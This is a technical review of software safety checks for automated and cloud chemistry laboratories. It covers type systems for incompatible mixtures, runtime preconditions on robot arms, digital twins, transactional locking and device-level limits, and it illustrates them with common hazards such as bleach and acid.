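Acid and bleach never meet in a real run, but the merged set doesn't show which side of the first branch the robot took. BioScript would reject this program too, because it gives the merged liquid a single type. If the protocol added bleach after either reading, the alarm would be correct, because a run with a high reading would produce chlorine.

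The author can remove the false alarm by moving the bleach step into the first branch, right after the water. The checker could also follow each combination of branches separately, but ten branches in a row make 1,024 combinations, and the checker would still have to detect that the two tests always give the same result.

A much more common kind of false alarm occurs even in protocols without branches. The checker correctly rejects the bleach oxidation without its bisulfite step, but it also rejects the safe version that includes the step. It assigns a mixture all the groups of its ingredients, so it still treats the flask as containing an oxidizer when the acid is added. A full table might even forbid the bisulfite step itself, because that step combines a reducing agent with an oxidizer.

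To fix this, the checker would need a rule that lets some steps remove a group. One molecule of bisulfite destroys one of hypochlorite, so the condition would be at least

n(bisulfite) ≥ n(hypochlorite)

where n is the number of moles. BioScript's types have no amounts to put into it. Even with them, the text of a protocol can't show that the reaction finished, which is why chemists often dip a test strip into the flask before they go on.

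### What the safety proof assumes

Ott and colleagues proved that a program that passes the type check never carries out an unsafe mix. They modeled a run as a series of steps, with no rule that allows an unsafe mix, so a program that reaches one gets stuck. They then proved a progress lemma, that a program that type-checks has either finished or can take another step, and a preservation lemma, that the rest of the program still type-checks after that step. Together, the lemmas imply that an accepted program never gets stuck.

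The proof assumes that the table is correct. If two real materials would react dangerously, the cell for their groups must be undefined. If they can mix safely, the cell must include the groups of whatever forms. If the table misses a danger, an accepted program can produce it.

Every variable must also contain a material that belongs to the groups in its type. A mislabeled bottle or a wrong entry in the software breaks this assumption. One published test may include such an entry. In it, Ott and colleagues give calcium hypochlorite the group number 1, which stands for strong non-oxidizing acids in the EPA and NOAA classification, but CAMEO Chemicals lists the compound as a strong oxidizer. This may be only a misprint, and the program rejected the mixture anyway. But a checker with that label would put hypochlorite in the same group as hydrochloric acid and would probably allow them to be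 mixed, even though the proof would still be valid.

The model of the run also assumes that liquids meet only when a mixing step combines them, and that a droplet leaves nothing behind after it goes into a mixture. On a real chip, whether this holds depends on how the compiler places and routes the droplets, which it does after the type check. The placement rules in *BioScript* keep at least one row of unused electrodes between neighboring operations, but the safety proof doesn't cover placement. The proof also doesn't apply once a programmer overrides a rejection, which BioScript allows.

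### How BioScript performed

Ott and colleagues tested the type system on five reported accidents, and it rejected all five. Two involved nitric acid, mixed with methanol in one case and with the solvent tetrachloroethylene in the other. The third involved mixing potassium hydride with diaminopropane. In the fourth, someone mixed two swimming-pool chemicals and supposedly made mustard gas. (Mustard gas contains sulfur and neither chemical does, so it was presumably another gas.) The fifth was an explosion after a student added acetone to a mixture of sulfuric acid and hydrogen peroxide.

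The type system also accepted 14 programs known to be safe, although the published results table lists only 13. The check is fast enough to run on every protocol. Compiling a program took 0.019 seconds on average, and solving the type constraints took 1.6 seconds, with a maximum of 4.2. Computing the table of groups took 31 minutes, but a laboratory would have to repeat that only when the classification changes.

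The results provide less evidence about accuracy. In four of the five accidents, the danger came from a single mixing step, so a simple lookup of the two reagents would have caught it. The safe programs were largely biological tests, such as copying DNA, detecting glucose, and measuring drugs with antibodies. They show that the check doesn't reject everything, but they don't show how often it would reject ordinary organic chemistry, where strong acids, bases and oxidizers are routine.

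Two further programs are closer to organic chemistry, and their results are not reassuring. Ott and colleagues found 275 published routes to the painkiller acetaminophen in a reaction database and wrote BioScript programs for two of them. The first mixes acetic acid, tetrahydrofuran, water and acetonitrile, and keeps the mixture at 20 °C for 12 hours. BioScript rejected it on the grounds that water and acetonitrile produce hydrogen cyanide. This looks like a false alarm, because the two liquids simply mix at room temperature, and chemists pump such mixtures through their instruments every day.

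BioScript accepted the second program, which mixes hydroxylamine hydrochloride with toluene and heats the mixture at 105 °C for 24 hours. Hydroxylamine salts can decompose violently when heated, and toluene is flammable and boils at about 111 °C. This program is arguably the more dangerous of the two, but the danger comes from heating, which the table doesn't cover.

Neither program, as written, would make acetaminophen. The accepted program leaves out hydroquinone, the starting material in the synthesis it is based on, and none of the four liquids in the rejected program could supply acetaminophen's benzene ring. A type checker can analyze only the reagents that a program lists, so a program can pass just because it leaves some out.

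### Storage and waste

Ott, Tan and colleagues, in *ChemStor*, apply the same classification to storing and disposing of chemicals. Here there are no steps to follow, only the question of which chemicals may share a container. ChemStor draws a graph in which each chemical is a point and a line joins each incompatible pair. It then assigns a container f(v) to each chemical v so that

f(u) ≠ f(v) for every joined pair (u, v)

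This is a graph coloring problem, with containers in place of colors. ChemStor uses the same solver as BioScript and also checks that the volumes fit.

Ott and colleagues reconstructed ten real accidents, filling in details such as shelf sizes where the reports left them out. ChemStor found a safe arrangement for each accident, in 1 to 23 milliseconds on average. An automated laboratory could use the method to assign rinses to waste bottles, so that bleach and acid never drain into the same bottle.

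One of the ten accidents also shows the limits of reactive groups. In 1997, students at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, dissolved malonic acid, potassium bromate and a cerium salt in water for a classroom demonstration of an oscillating reaction. The class ended without incident, but during cleanup someone swept the dry powders spilled around the balances into a waste container, which ended up under a leaky sink. After everyone had left, water dripped onto the powders and started a fire that seriously damaged the laboratory.

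ChemStor's graph joins water to each of the three powders, so ChemStor keeps water out of the container. But the students had just combined the same four substances safely at a different concentration. A large volume of water dilutes the reagents and absorbs their heat, while a few drops on dry powder do neither. A table of groups has to allow both mixtures or forbid both. The graph also has no lines between the powders, even though bromate is a strong oxidizer that can burn malonic acid. A more cautious table would probably have kept those two apart as well.

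### What reactive groups leave out

BioScript has the same limitations. It gives the same result for a drop of acid as for a liter, whatever the concentration, though more concentrated reagents can release far more heat. It also can't express the standard rule to add concentrated acid to water and not water to acid, because both orders produce the same set of groups and the table gives one answer for each pair. This kind of check uses the order of steps only to determine what is already in the vessel when something is added.

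The rate of an addition doesn't affect the verdict either. The mixing rule includes a time t but requires only that t be a number, so a reagent added over ten minutes gets the same verdict as one added all at once.

Temperature is missing for a similar reason. The formal language in the safety proof has steps for mixing, splitting, measuring, branching and looping, but none for heating. Hypochlorite decomposes into chlorine and oxygen in hot water, according to CAMEO Chemicals' *SODIUM HYPOCHLORITE*, so a protocol could release chlorine just by heating a flask of bleach. The checker would miss this because nothing new enters the flask to trigger a lookup.

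Ott and colleagues propose adding temperature, acidity, volume and concentration to the types. To keep the table finite, they would divide a property such as concentration into low, medium and high ranges. Three ranges each for concentration and volume would turn 68 groups into 612 and the 2,346 pairs into 187,578. A computer can easily handle a table that size, but someone has to find out what happens in each case, and the available databases don't record it. For flask chemistry, it may be more practical to use the groups to find suspicious pairs and then estimate the heat and gas only for those.

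BioScript can also miss hazards from new products. It has a library assign groups to the products it can predict, but an unpredicted side product gets none. This is a bigger concern for a self-driving laboratory, which may exist to make compounds that are in no database, than for one that repeats known tests. Reagents missing from the table raise a similar problem. The mixing rule also tests a mixture's ingredients only against each other, not a product against the leftover ingredients, so it relies on the original ratings to cover such follow-on reactions. Because the table covers only pairs, it can't represent a hazard that needs three chemicals at once.

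Residues are easier to handle. In BioScript's model, a droplet leaves nothing behind when it joins a mixture, but a drained flask still has a film of liquid on the glass. The vessel-by-vessel version therefore keeps the old groups until the vessel is washed. It should run after the compiler has expanded the protocol, because the original text doesn't include the rinses that the compiler adds.

### Proof before the run and feedback during it

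*Technical Perspective*, an introduction published with the 2021 summary of BioScript, mentions a later platform called Puddle, which also runs experiments on droplet chips but relies on feedback during the run instead of static checks. Feedback suits physical faults, such as a droplet sticking or evaporating, because checking the program beforehand can't detect them.

Feedback is much less useful for incompatible chemicals, because a sensor can detect the reaction only after the reagents have met. According to CAMEO Chemicals, the reactions of calcium hypochlorite with methanol, ethanol and other alcohols can become violent after a delay, so a steady temperature just after the addition would be little evidence that the mixture is safe. A static check needs only the names of the two reagents and a table of forbidden pairs.

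At run time, however, the software can detect which branch the protocol took. *BioScript* describes an additional check that the system can make before each mix. The software looks up the two materials and, if they are Incompatible, either stops or asks the user whether to go ahead. In the pH example, this check would let the robot add bleach after a low reading, since the flask would contain only water.

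A laboratory could divide the work between the static check and the run-time check. For each vessel, the static checker would keep a second set of only the groups present on every path, taking the intersection instead of the union where branches rejoin. If a forbidden pair appears in these sets, the protocol is dangerous whichever branches run, and the checker can reject it. If a pair appears only in the union sets, the checker can leave the decision to the run-time check, provided the protocol can stop safely just before the addition.

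## Checking each step against the state of the laboratory

A check just before a command runs needs an accurate record of the laboratory at that moment. The orchestration layer is the natural place to keep that record, because commands from every run pass through it. The layer can look up whether the centrifuge door is open now, or whether yesterday's run left acid in the waste bottle.

The most fully tested check of this kind is meant to stop robot arms from breaking things, a simpler problem than chlorine. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues describe a tool they built for the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (2024). An arm there carries vials between a solid-dosing device, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a shaker and a hotplate, and students program the setup in Python. More than once, a programmer forgot the command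 that opens the dosing device's glass door, and the door broke.

Firmware already kept each of the laboratory's devices within its own limits, such as a maximum hotplate temperature, but it couldn't prevent accidents involving two devices. Programmers also wrote checks into their scripts, such as a 10 mg limit on doses. These checks were scattered through the code, and each new script needed its own.

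### Preconditions and postconditions

RABIT puts the checks in one place. It sorts equipment into four types:

- A container holds a substance and usually has a stopper.
- A robot arm moves around and can pick up, carry and place objects.
- A dosing system adds substances to a container.
- An action device heats, stirs, shakes or does something else that it can start and stop.

Each type has state variables, such as whether a door is open or whether an arm is holding something. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before RABIT allows it, and postconditions, which should be true afterwards.

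| Action | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm into a device | The device's door is open | The arm is inside the device |
| Pick up a vial | The arm is holding nothing | The arm is holding a vial |
| Place a vial | The arm is holding a vial | The arm is holding nothing |

To find the rules, Wattoo and colleagues studied three months of recorded commands, read the laboratory's scripts and talked to its researchers. They found 11 general rules and four that apply only to the Hein Lab. Several general rules concern doors. The arm may not enter a device whose door is closed, and the door may not close while the arm is inside. Others require a container with something in it to be in place before a device starts heating or shaking. Liquids and solids may move only between containers without stoppers. The last general rule caps settings such as temperature and stirring speed.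 Three of the four local rules concern the centrifuge, and the other allows liquid into a container only if solid is already there.

RABIT then runs a loop:

1. Read the current state of every device.
2. Intercept the next command before it reaches its device.
3. Test the command's preconditions. If one is false, stop the experiment and alert the user.
4. If the command moves an arm, simulate the path and stop if the arm would hit something. Without the simulator, check only that the destination is free.
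5. Work out the expected state from the postconditions, then send the command.
6. Read the devices again. If their state differs from the expected one, stop and report a malfunction. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the new state.

A static check can't do the last step, because it has to treat the door as open once the protocol has given the command to open it. RABIT instead reads the door's position after the command.

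### What RABIT caught

Wattoo and colleagues first broke each rule on purpose, using the simulator and a testbed of cheap robot arms with cardboard and toy devices. RABIT caught every violation, which shows that they had programmed the rules correctly, but this test can't reveal missing rules.

In a harder test, a collaborator played the part of an inexperienced programmer and made 16 potentially unsafe changes to the scripts, such as deleting a line, reordering commands or entering wrong coordinates. RABIT caught 8 of them. It caught 12 after the team revised it, and 13 once they also added the simulator. It raised no false alarms throughout the testing, which matters because researchers learn to ignore a system that often stops them for no reason.

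The figure of 8 is the best guide to how RABIT would perform on new mistakes, because the team revised it after seeing which ones it had missed. But that figure comes from only 16 changes made by one person, and Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating their detection rates as predictions for real laboratories.

Some of the misses were geometric. RABIT could not reliably place two arms from different manufacturers on one map, because converting between their coordinates gave an average error of 3 cm. The team solved this by letting only one arm move at a time or by putting a virtual wall between the arms. They also corrected RABIT's failure to account for a vial in the gripper, which had let the vial hit the platform before any alarm.

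It could not fix the missing-vial case. When the collaborator removed the command to pick up a vial, the experiment carried on without one. The rules require the arm to be holding a vial before it places one, but the gripper had no sensor to detect a vial. In a real synthesis, the dosing system might then pour acid onto the bench while the software recorded the acid as being in a vial.

The severity ratings also reflect a concern with equipment. Wattoo and colleagues rate wasted chemicals, for example from a spilled solid, as the least severe outcome. The version that caught 12 changes caught all six that could have broken expensive devices, but only one of the three that would have wasted chemicals. That low rating may be fair for the solids the Hein Lab was dosing, but spilling a toxic powder can be far worse than breaking a door.

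RABIT alone adds a delay of about 0.03 seconds, or 1.5%. With the simulator, the delay rises to about 2 seconds, which more than doubles the running time. Most of that delay comes from the simulator's graphical interface, which the team plans to bypass.

Setting up RABIT takes longer. After half an hour of training, a Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment and one local rule, and the team then spent about four hours debugging the result. One error was a position with a minus sign instead of a plus sign. A mistake like that puts a device in the wrong place on RABIT's map, so the tool could approve a step that causes a collision. The researcher liked RABIT but said they couldn't have set it up without help.

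When a precondition fails, RABIT halts the script, as the Hein Lab recommended. Wattoo and colleagues point out that halting can itself be dangerous. If the arm stops while holding a volatile substance, someone may bump into it. They suggest moving to a safe state in such cases. Halting also cancels the remaining steps, which might include turning off a hotplate or adding the bisulfite.

### Chemistry as a precondition

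RABIT's general rules would allow the bleach protocol with the bisulfite left out. The flask has no stopper and isn't full, and the acid bottle isn't empty, so adding the acid satisfies all of them. The Hein Lab's rule that liquid may be added only after solid would stop the protocol, but only because the flask contains no solid, and it would stop the safe version for the same reason. None of the published rules depends on which solid or liquid is involved.

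The rule about solids may suit the laboratory's solubility measurements, but it could require chemicals to be added in a dangerous order. Chemists usually dissolve sodium hydroxide by adding the pellets to water a few at a time, because dissolving them releases a lot of heat. RABIT would block that procedure but allow water to be added to all the pellets at once.

However, researchers can add their own rules, and a chemical rule would fit the same structure. Let G(v) be the set of reactive groups in vessel v, and let G(x) be the groups of the reagent x that a command would add. The rule would be:

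```
Action:         add x to v
Precondition:   no group in G(x) is incompatible with any group in G(v)
Postcondition:  G(v) becomes G(v) ∪ G(x)
```

This applies BioScript's vessel-by-vessel check to one command at a time. Because the sets carry over between runs, the check would stop the robot from rinsing bleach into a waste bottle that already contained acid.

*LabGuard* (2026) describes a system that comes close to this. It converts laboratory rules written in ordinary language into checks on a robot's actions. For each registered container, it records the substances, volume, temperature and capacity. Before each action, the system checks for incompatible mixing, overflow, excessive temperature, steps out of order, missing protective equipment and improper waste handling. If it finds no violation, it updates the container's record so that later checks use the new contents. If the system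 converts a rule incorrectly, it may not stop the actions that the rule was meant to prevent.

Other systems apply the word "safety" to tests that leave chemistry out. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a "Tri-layer Runtime Safety Gate" for AI agents that control a laboratory robot. An action a goes ahead in state s only if it passes three tests:

Γ(s, a) = Γ_intf(s, a) ∧ Γ_proc(s, a) ∧ Γ_phys(s, a)

The symbol ∧ means "and." Γ_intf tests whether the request is well formed. Γ_proc tests whether it fits the current point in the experiment, so the arm can't pick up a pH meter while it is still holding a test tube. Γ_phys tests whether the action and any measurement are physically feasible. These tests cover only form and executability, so an agent could pass all three while adding acid to bleach.

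Better device readings aren't always enough, because some hazards don't appear in any device's interface. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) gives the example of a centrifuge, where the danger depends on whether the rotor is sealed, what is in the tubes and what biosafety rules the facility follows. Someone has to enter those facts into the laboratory's record before a precondition can use them. Heat can also be easy to miss, because a plate sealer stays hot after it finishes and may still be unsafe to touch when it reports "idle".

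### Permitted states as inequalities

Preconditions like RABIT's are mostly yes-or-no statements. *Safe-SDL*, which appeared in February 2026, proposes a more general scheme that also covers quantities. It starts from the problem that an AI model can write a valid command that is physically unsafe to carry out, which it calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap." In terms of the four questions, a protocol can be well formed (the first question) and its chemistry still dangerous (the last).

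The scheme describes the laboratory by a long list of numbers, x, which includes temperatures, pressures, positions, stocks of material and progress through the procedure. The permitted states are those that satisfy every one of m inequalities:

C = { x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m }

For the bleach protocol in its 250 mL flask, three of the inequalities might be:

- Temperature: T − 40 ≤ 0, with T in °C
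- Volume: V − 200 ≤ 0, with V in mL
- Compatibility: min(n_bleach, n_acid) ≤ 0, with both amounts in moles

The third rule holds only when at least one of the two chemicals is absent. Before the protocol adds acid, n_acid is zero, so the state is permitted. If the protocol leaves out the bisulfite, adding acid makes both amounts positive and breaks the rule. If it includes enough bisulfite, n_bleach falls to zero first, and the protocol can then add the acid. Tracking the amounts avoids the false alarm that comes from checking reactive groups alone, if the software correctly models how bisulfite reacts with bleach.

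*Safe-SDL* also proposes a controller that corrects commands while the equipment is running. For temperature, define the margin h = T_max − T, which must stay at or above zero. The controller limits how fast the margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −γh, which is the same as dT/dt ≤ γ(T_max − T)

The constant γ sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose T_max is 60 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 20 °C, the mixture may warm by up to 4 °C per minute. At 50 °C, the limit is 1 °C per minute, and at 60 °C the mixture may not warm any further. If the AI's requested heating would exceed the limit, the controller uses the permitted setting closest to the request.

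This works for a heater, which the controller can turn down. *Safe-SDL* notes that the method assumes the controls have enough influence over the dangerous quantity. Adding a reagent may break that assumption, because nobody can take the reagent back out. Once the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, the controller has no safe setting left, so the check has to happen before the addition.

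### Six phases for one command

For that purpose, *Safe-SDL* treats each physical operation as a transaction, a term from databases for a group of changes that must either all succeed or all fail. Its protocol, called CRUTD, has these phases:

1. Create: the AI requests a change, and the system logs the request and the reasoning behind it.
2. Read: the system locks the equipment and materials involved and records their current state.
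3. Undergo: a digital twin simulates the change, including the states it passes through on the way.
4. Test: the system compares the simulated states with the permitted ones, allowing for uncertainty in the model.
5. Do: the equipment carries out the command, and the system aborts if sensor readings stray too far from the simulation.
6. Confirm: the system checks that the laboratory has reached the intended state and releases the locks.

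A failure in testing or execution aborts the transaction. Simulating the whole path is important for chemistry because a reaction can start and end at 20 °C but become dangerously hot in between.

*Safe-SDL* illustrates the protocol with an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction. To finish quickly, an AI planner proposes adding all of the catalyst at once. The digital twin predicts that the temperature would jump to 300 °C, far beyond what the reactor's cooling can handle. The system rejects the command and advises a slower addition. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. This version passes, and the temperature stays within limits.

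Some invented figures show why the slower addition could help. Suppose the reaction releases 168 kJ in total and the mixture takes 0.6 kJ to warm by 1 °C. If no heat escapes, the temperature rises by

168 / 0.6 = 280 °C

which takes it from 20 °C to 300 °C. (In practice, the solvent would probably boil first, which brings its own dangers.) Spread evenly over 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, the same heat comes to about 93 watts. A cooling jacket that removes 150 watts could keep up. If all the heat came out in one minute, it would amount to 2,800 watts.

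The calculation assumes that the reaction proceeds only as fast as the pump runs. That is roughly true when the pump adds a reactant that the reaction uses up at once, so stopping the pump stops the heat. But a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up. If all the reactants are already in the flask, the first few drops of catalyst might be enough to drive the whole reaction, even after the pump stops. Slow addition would still give a gentler start, but a good check would also simulate a cooling failure after ten minutes.

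The check would need figures for how much heat the reaction releases, how fast it runs and how well the reactor removes heat. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that these figures may not exist for a new reaction, and recommends cautious assumptions until someone has measured them.

### What happened and what is proposed

*Safe-SDL* presents the exothermic case as a "documented intervention" and connects it to UniLabOS, an operating system for laboratories. But the paper doesn't give the reaction, scale, date or any measured temperatures. The original account of the system, *UniLabOS* (2025), doesn't report such an event.

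That account describes four demonstrations of UniLabOS. The first was on a liquid-handling workstation. In the second, UniLabOS ran a two-step organic synthesis and made 5.3 g of product. In the third, it coordinated separate stations that mixed battery electrolytes, assembled cells and tested them. In the fourth, it switched an electrolysis system to a gentler mode to protect the catalyst when the water became too impure. That response was automatic and triggered by a measured chemical condition, but it came during the run and involved no rejected command or predicted temperature spike.

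UniLabOS can simulate commands before it sends them. According to *UniLabOS*, the simulation checks for collisions, movements the equipment can't make and protocol violations, and on the liquid handler it also tracks volumes. Predicting a runaway reaction would require a model of heat and reaction rates, which the paper doesn't describe. Vessel records can include "material compatibility," but the demonstrations don't show the system using that field to reject a mixture.

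The two works use CRUTD differently. In UniLabOS, the letters stand for Create, Read, Update, Transfer and Delete, operations on records of materials. *Safe-SDL* turns them into the phases of a safety check. The closing note in *Safe-SDL* leaves "empirical deployment results" to future versions.

The exothermic case may have some unpublished basis, since the Safe-SDL team thanks the UniLabOS developers for work that informed the design. Without the details, it is best read as an illustration of how the protocol should work. UniLabOS has demonstrated the bookkeeping that such a protocol would depend on.

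The organic synthesis would have been a good test of a chemical check. Its first step uses a Grignard reagent, which reacts violently with water, and later steps wash the product with water several times. When the software worked out the route, volumes, pumps and valves for each transfer, it could also have checked the reactive groups to confirm that no water would reach unreacted Grignard reagent.

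### Why the system locks things

A correct check can still approve a dangerous command if the laboratory changes before the command runs. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. It can happen whenever two runs share something, as in this example with a waste bottle:

| Moment | Run A | Run B | Waste bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the bottle and passes | | Empty |
| 2 | | Checks the bottle and passes | Empty |
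| 3 | Rinses bleach into it | | Bleach |
| 4 | | Rinses acid into it | Bleach and acid, which release chlorine |

Both checks were correct when the software made them. A lock prevents the accident by giving run A sole use of the bottle from before its check until the software has recorded the bleach. Run B has to wait, and its check then fails because the bottle contains bleach.

The lock has to cover everything the check relied on. If the two runs use different pumps and the software locks only the pumps, both rinses still go ahead. UniLabOS could protect the bottle as well, because it treats vessels as resources and checks locks before each transfer. Its host computer also confirms that a device is free before sending a command, but that check alone wouldn't be enough here.

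Locks can also create hazards. If run A needs to drain a half-finished reaction but run B has locked the waste bottle for an hour, the reaction continues while run A waits. It is safer to reserve the bottle before the reaction starts, as AlabOS does by making a task reserve all its resources in advance.

Software locks don't stop a researcher from swapping a bottle by hand, and they don't stop chemicals from reacting while a check runs. If a detailed simulation takes 20 minutes, a warm mixture may have changed a good deal before it finishes. The software can reduce this problem by reading the sensors again just before it sends the command for the next step, and by making each approval expire after a set time.

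### When the record and the flask disagree

UniLabOS tracks material transfers like database transactions, which can be undone completely if they fail. It updates its record of a transfer only after the devices confirm it, and if the result doesn't match the expected one, it rolls the record back and reports an error. This keeps the record from showing transfers that never happened.

But a rollback changes only the record. Suppose a pump jams after delivering 5 of 10 mL of acid. If the software restores the old record, which lists no acid in the flask, the next check will allow bleach to be added.

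According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), communication delays, timeouts and mechanical faults can cause the equipment's real actions to differ from what the software has acknowledged. It recommends marking each operation as acknowledged, physically verified or unresolved. If the addition of an acid is unresolved, a hazard check should treat the flask as possibly containing the acid, but an executability check should assume the acid is missing, since later steps that need it can't rely on it being there.

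Restarts raise the same problem on a larger scale. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a self-driving laboratory whose software checks its saved record against the actual state of the laboratory when it starts up. If the program stopped unexpectedly in the middle of a campaign, the software puts the robot into an error state instead of continuing. It restarts automatically after many other faults, such as a lost connection. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, a person has to step in, and the software saves the count so that restarting the server doesn't reset it. In a chemistry laboratory, the decision to restart should also depend on what is in the flask, because losing a connection for even a few seconds can interrupt an addition that should have been slow and steady.

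UniLabOS handled a milder version of this in the electrolyte demonstration. When the team disconnected the computer at the assembly station, the scheduler paused the tasks that depended on it and let the mixing station continue. After the connection returned, the two sides reconciled their records. The test shows that the software can recover its records, though pausing a battery assembly is much safer than pausing a reaction that gives off heat.

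### VERID checks twice

VERID, the digital twin from researchers at Google, is designed to account for changes in the laboratory. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (October 2026) describes how it keeps one continuous record of the equipment across runs, including the contents and liquid height of every well. When an AI agent proposes a block of commands, VERID copies the current record and runs the block on the copy. When the agent later submits the block for execution, VERID checks it again against the live record. In supervised runs, a person's approval applies only to the exact script that passed the check, so the agent can't change it afterwards.

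PRISM's digital twin checks for collisions and misplaced plates, and VERID also tracks liquids. VERID can catch attempts to draw from an empty well, overfill a well or pipette into a plate with its lid on. In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together. The tips span 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so VERID rejected the move, and the agent switched to seven tips.

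The new plan passed, but it caused a problem that VERID didn't model. Mixing the dye left a film inside the seven tips, which later washed into the wells. Each of those wells received about 41% more dye than the record showed, while the eighth tip, which had stayed dry, delivered the right amount. The agent eventually worked this out by running an experiment in which a different tip stayed dry. The error spoiled some measurements here, but with a reactive chemical, later hazard checks would use the wrong amount.

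The published tests support VERID's handling of geometry, volumes and recovery after faults. They don't show whether its chemical compatibility rules work, because all three case studies used food dyes and water, so there were no incompatible chemicals to reject.

A simulation's safety predictions can differ from what happens on real equipment. *SafeLab*, a set of simulated laboratory tasks presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, includes liquids that can spill. *SafeLab* replayed 50 simulated runs on real equipment, and the safety outcome matched in 43 (86%). For a check made before execution, the most important mismatches are runs that look safe in simulation but are unsafe on real equipment. Even perfect agreement on spills would be little evidence that a simulation can predict reactions, which need a different kind of model.

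### Limits built into the driver

Anthropic proposes putting limits one level lower, in the software that controls each device. Its Model Hardware Standard, released as a research preview in August 2026, defines a common driver for laboratory and factory equipment. An AI agent uses simple commands to read or set values such as temperature. The device's owners describe it in ordinary language, and the driver turns their description into a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

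The agent can send commands directly or write a script that runs without it, which is useful for long or fast operations. Every route to the device goes through the driver, so a limit set there applies in both cases. Zhang and colleagues likewise require every action in their design to pass the same safety check before it reaches a device, and they require the device's interlocks to work regardless of how confident the AI model is.

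The published evidence comes from early users. noze's *Model Hardware Standard* reports a test at Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers set up six faults on a system with a liquid handler, a plate reader and a robot arm: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, a device that didn't respond and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved. This is a good result, but the sample is small and all six faults concern the state of the equipment.

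The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* also gives a mechanical example of a limit, the speed and angles of a robot arm. Anthropic's announcement describes no check on which chemicals an agent may combine. According to noze, the full specification wasn't public as of 29 August, so it may contain more than the announcement.

Limits on single devices may not prevent problems caused by earlier steps. In a trial at the biotechnology company Genentech, Anthropic's model Claude was adjusting how fast a robot pipetted a protein solution when the solution foamed. Claude treated the resulting errors as a software problem and tried again in the same well, which made more foam. Each attempt may well have been within the pipette's limits, because the trouble came from what earlier attempts had done to the liquid. Researchers had to explain that the bubbles were a physical problem and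 that the robot should move to a clean well.

The driver could enforce a chemical limit, such as by rejecting a command to heat a flask of ether to 60 °C, if the orchestration layer sent it a list of the flask's contents with each command. If the orchestration layer also sent the time the list was last updated, the driver could reject a command to heat a flask whose contents the software had not recently confirmed.

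## What cloud laboratories check between submission and execution

In a cloud laboratory, the person who writes a protocol and the people who load the bottles usually work for different organizations. A thorough hazard check would need information from both, because the customer knows what the experiment is for and what is in any samples they send, while the operator knows which instruments are free, what the waste containers hold and what other customers are running.

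### Which cloud laboratories run chemical reactions

The cloud laboratories that clearly take outside orders in 2026 mostly do biology. Emerald Cloud Lab offers remote life sciences research, according to its home page, *Transcend the LAB*. *How Emerald Cloud Lab is revolutionizing the laboratory using AWS*, by two of its engineers, Smith and Hou, describes more than 200 kinds of instrument and an emphasis on biotechnology. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, opened a Cloud Lab as part of a 2026 plan to move its research services onto robots. A customer submits a protocol and receives a feasibility report and a price.

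Two other systems did handle chemical synthesis. In January 2020, Eli Lilly and the automation company Strateos launched a laboratory in San Diego that combined synthesis, purification, analysis and testing, and that scientists controlled through a web page. In 2023, Strateos shifted toward building private cloud laboratories at customers' sites. Lilly then sold most of the San Diego laboratory to the research company Arctoris, which moved the automation to Oxford, as Fierce Biotech reported. Another company, SpiroChem, acquired the chemistry platform (Arctoris, 2024). The original synthesis service is therefore gone, and it is unclear whether Strateos still runs a laboratory for outside customers.

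The other is IBM's RoboRXN, which IBM Research's *RoboRXN* describes as a way to spare chemists the tedium of programming automation hardware. The user enters a target molecule in a web browser, and a model helps them work backward to a synthesis route. A second model then suggests the actions for each reaction, and software converts those into robot instructions, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Predicting experimental steps for arbitrary chemical equations*. Chemistry World reported that the system could in principle accept requests from researchers anywhere. It is also unclear whether it still can in 2026.

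The public descriptions of RoboRXN, Strateos's software and Ginkgo's Cloud Lab don't set out any hazard rules. Strateos, for example, lists workflow design, scheduling, reagent supply and request management among its software's functions. All three companies may have private rules. Emerald publishes far more, so it is the only one of the four where an outsider can follow an order in any detail.

### An order at Emerald

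Emerald's customers write experiments in Symbolic Lab Language (SLL), a library of laboratory functions, or build them by pointing and clicking. Each experiment function produces a protocol, which then goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Who handles it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Software tests whether the samples and settings are valid | Customer | The software, by reporting errors |
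| Cart | The protocol waits for confirmation | Customer | Customer |
| Backlog | The protocol waits for a "thread," a share of laboratory capacity that the customer has bought | Customer, who sets the order | Customer or Emerald |
| Accepted | The protocol waits for instruments and materials | Emerald | Customer or Emerald |
| Running | Staff and instruments carry it out | Emerald | Emerald |

The customer decides whether to go ahead with a protocol. Emerald Cloud Lab's *ConfirmProtocol* describes a function that moves a protocol from the cart to the set that the laboratory will run as soon as possible. According to the company's *Experiment Tracking And Management*, the customer can also return a confirmed protocol to the cart or cancel it permanently. The company records the protocol's author and the dates it was confirmed, joined the queue and started.

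Only members of a "Finance Team," who share an account for paying charges, may create and queue experiments. This permission is based on billing and doesn't show that a member understands chemical hazards, such as those posed by oxidizers.

Emerald Cloud Lab's *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (2023) allows Emerald to refuse any experiment for any reason and to inspect samples and protocols for safety, but it doesn't commit Emerald to having a chemist read each protocol before it runs. Emerald Cloud Lab's *CloudCase Pragma x ECL*, a customer case study, presents having no consulting layer between design and execution as an advantage, because customers keep all the scientific decisions. Lab Manager reports that Emerald's staff run experiments exactly as the customer specifies. A technician might well notice that the bleach protocol has no bisulfite step, but no published rule requires anyone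 to check for one.

### What Emerald's software tests

Emerald Cloud Lab has a validity check for each kind of experiment. The check for heating and shaking samples, *ValidExperimentIncubateQ* (2018), returns True if every test passes and False otherwise. It can also print the individual tests, which is more useful to someone who has to fix the order.

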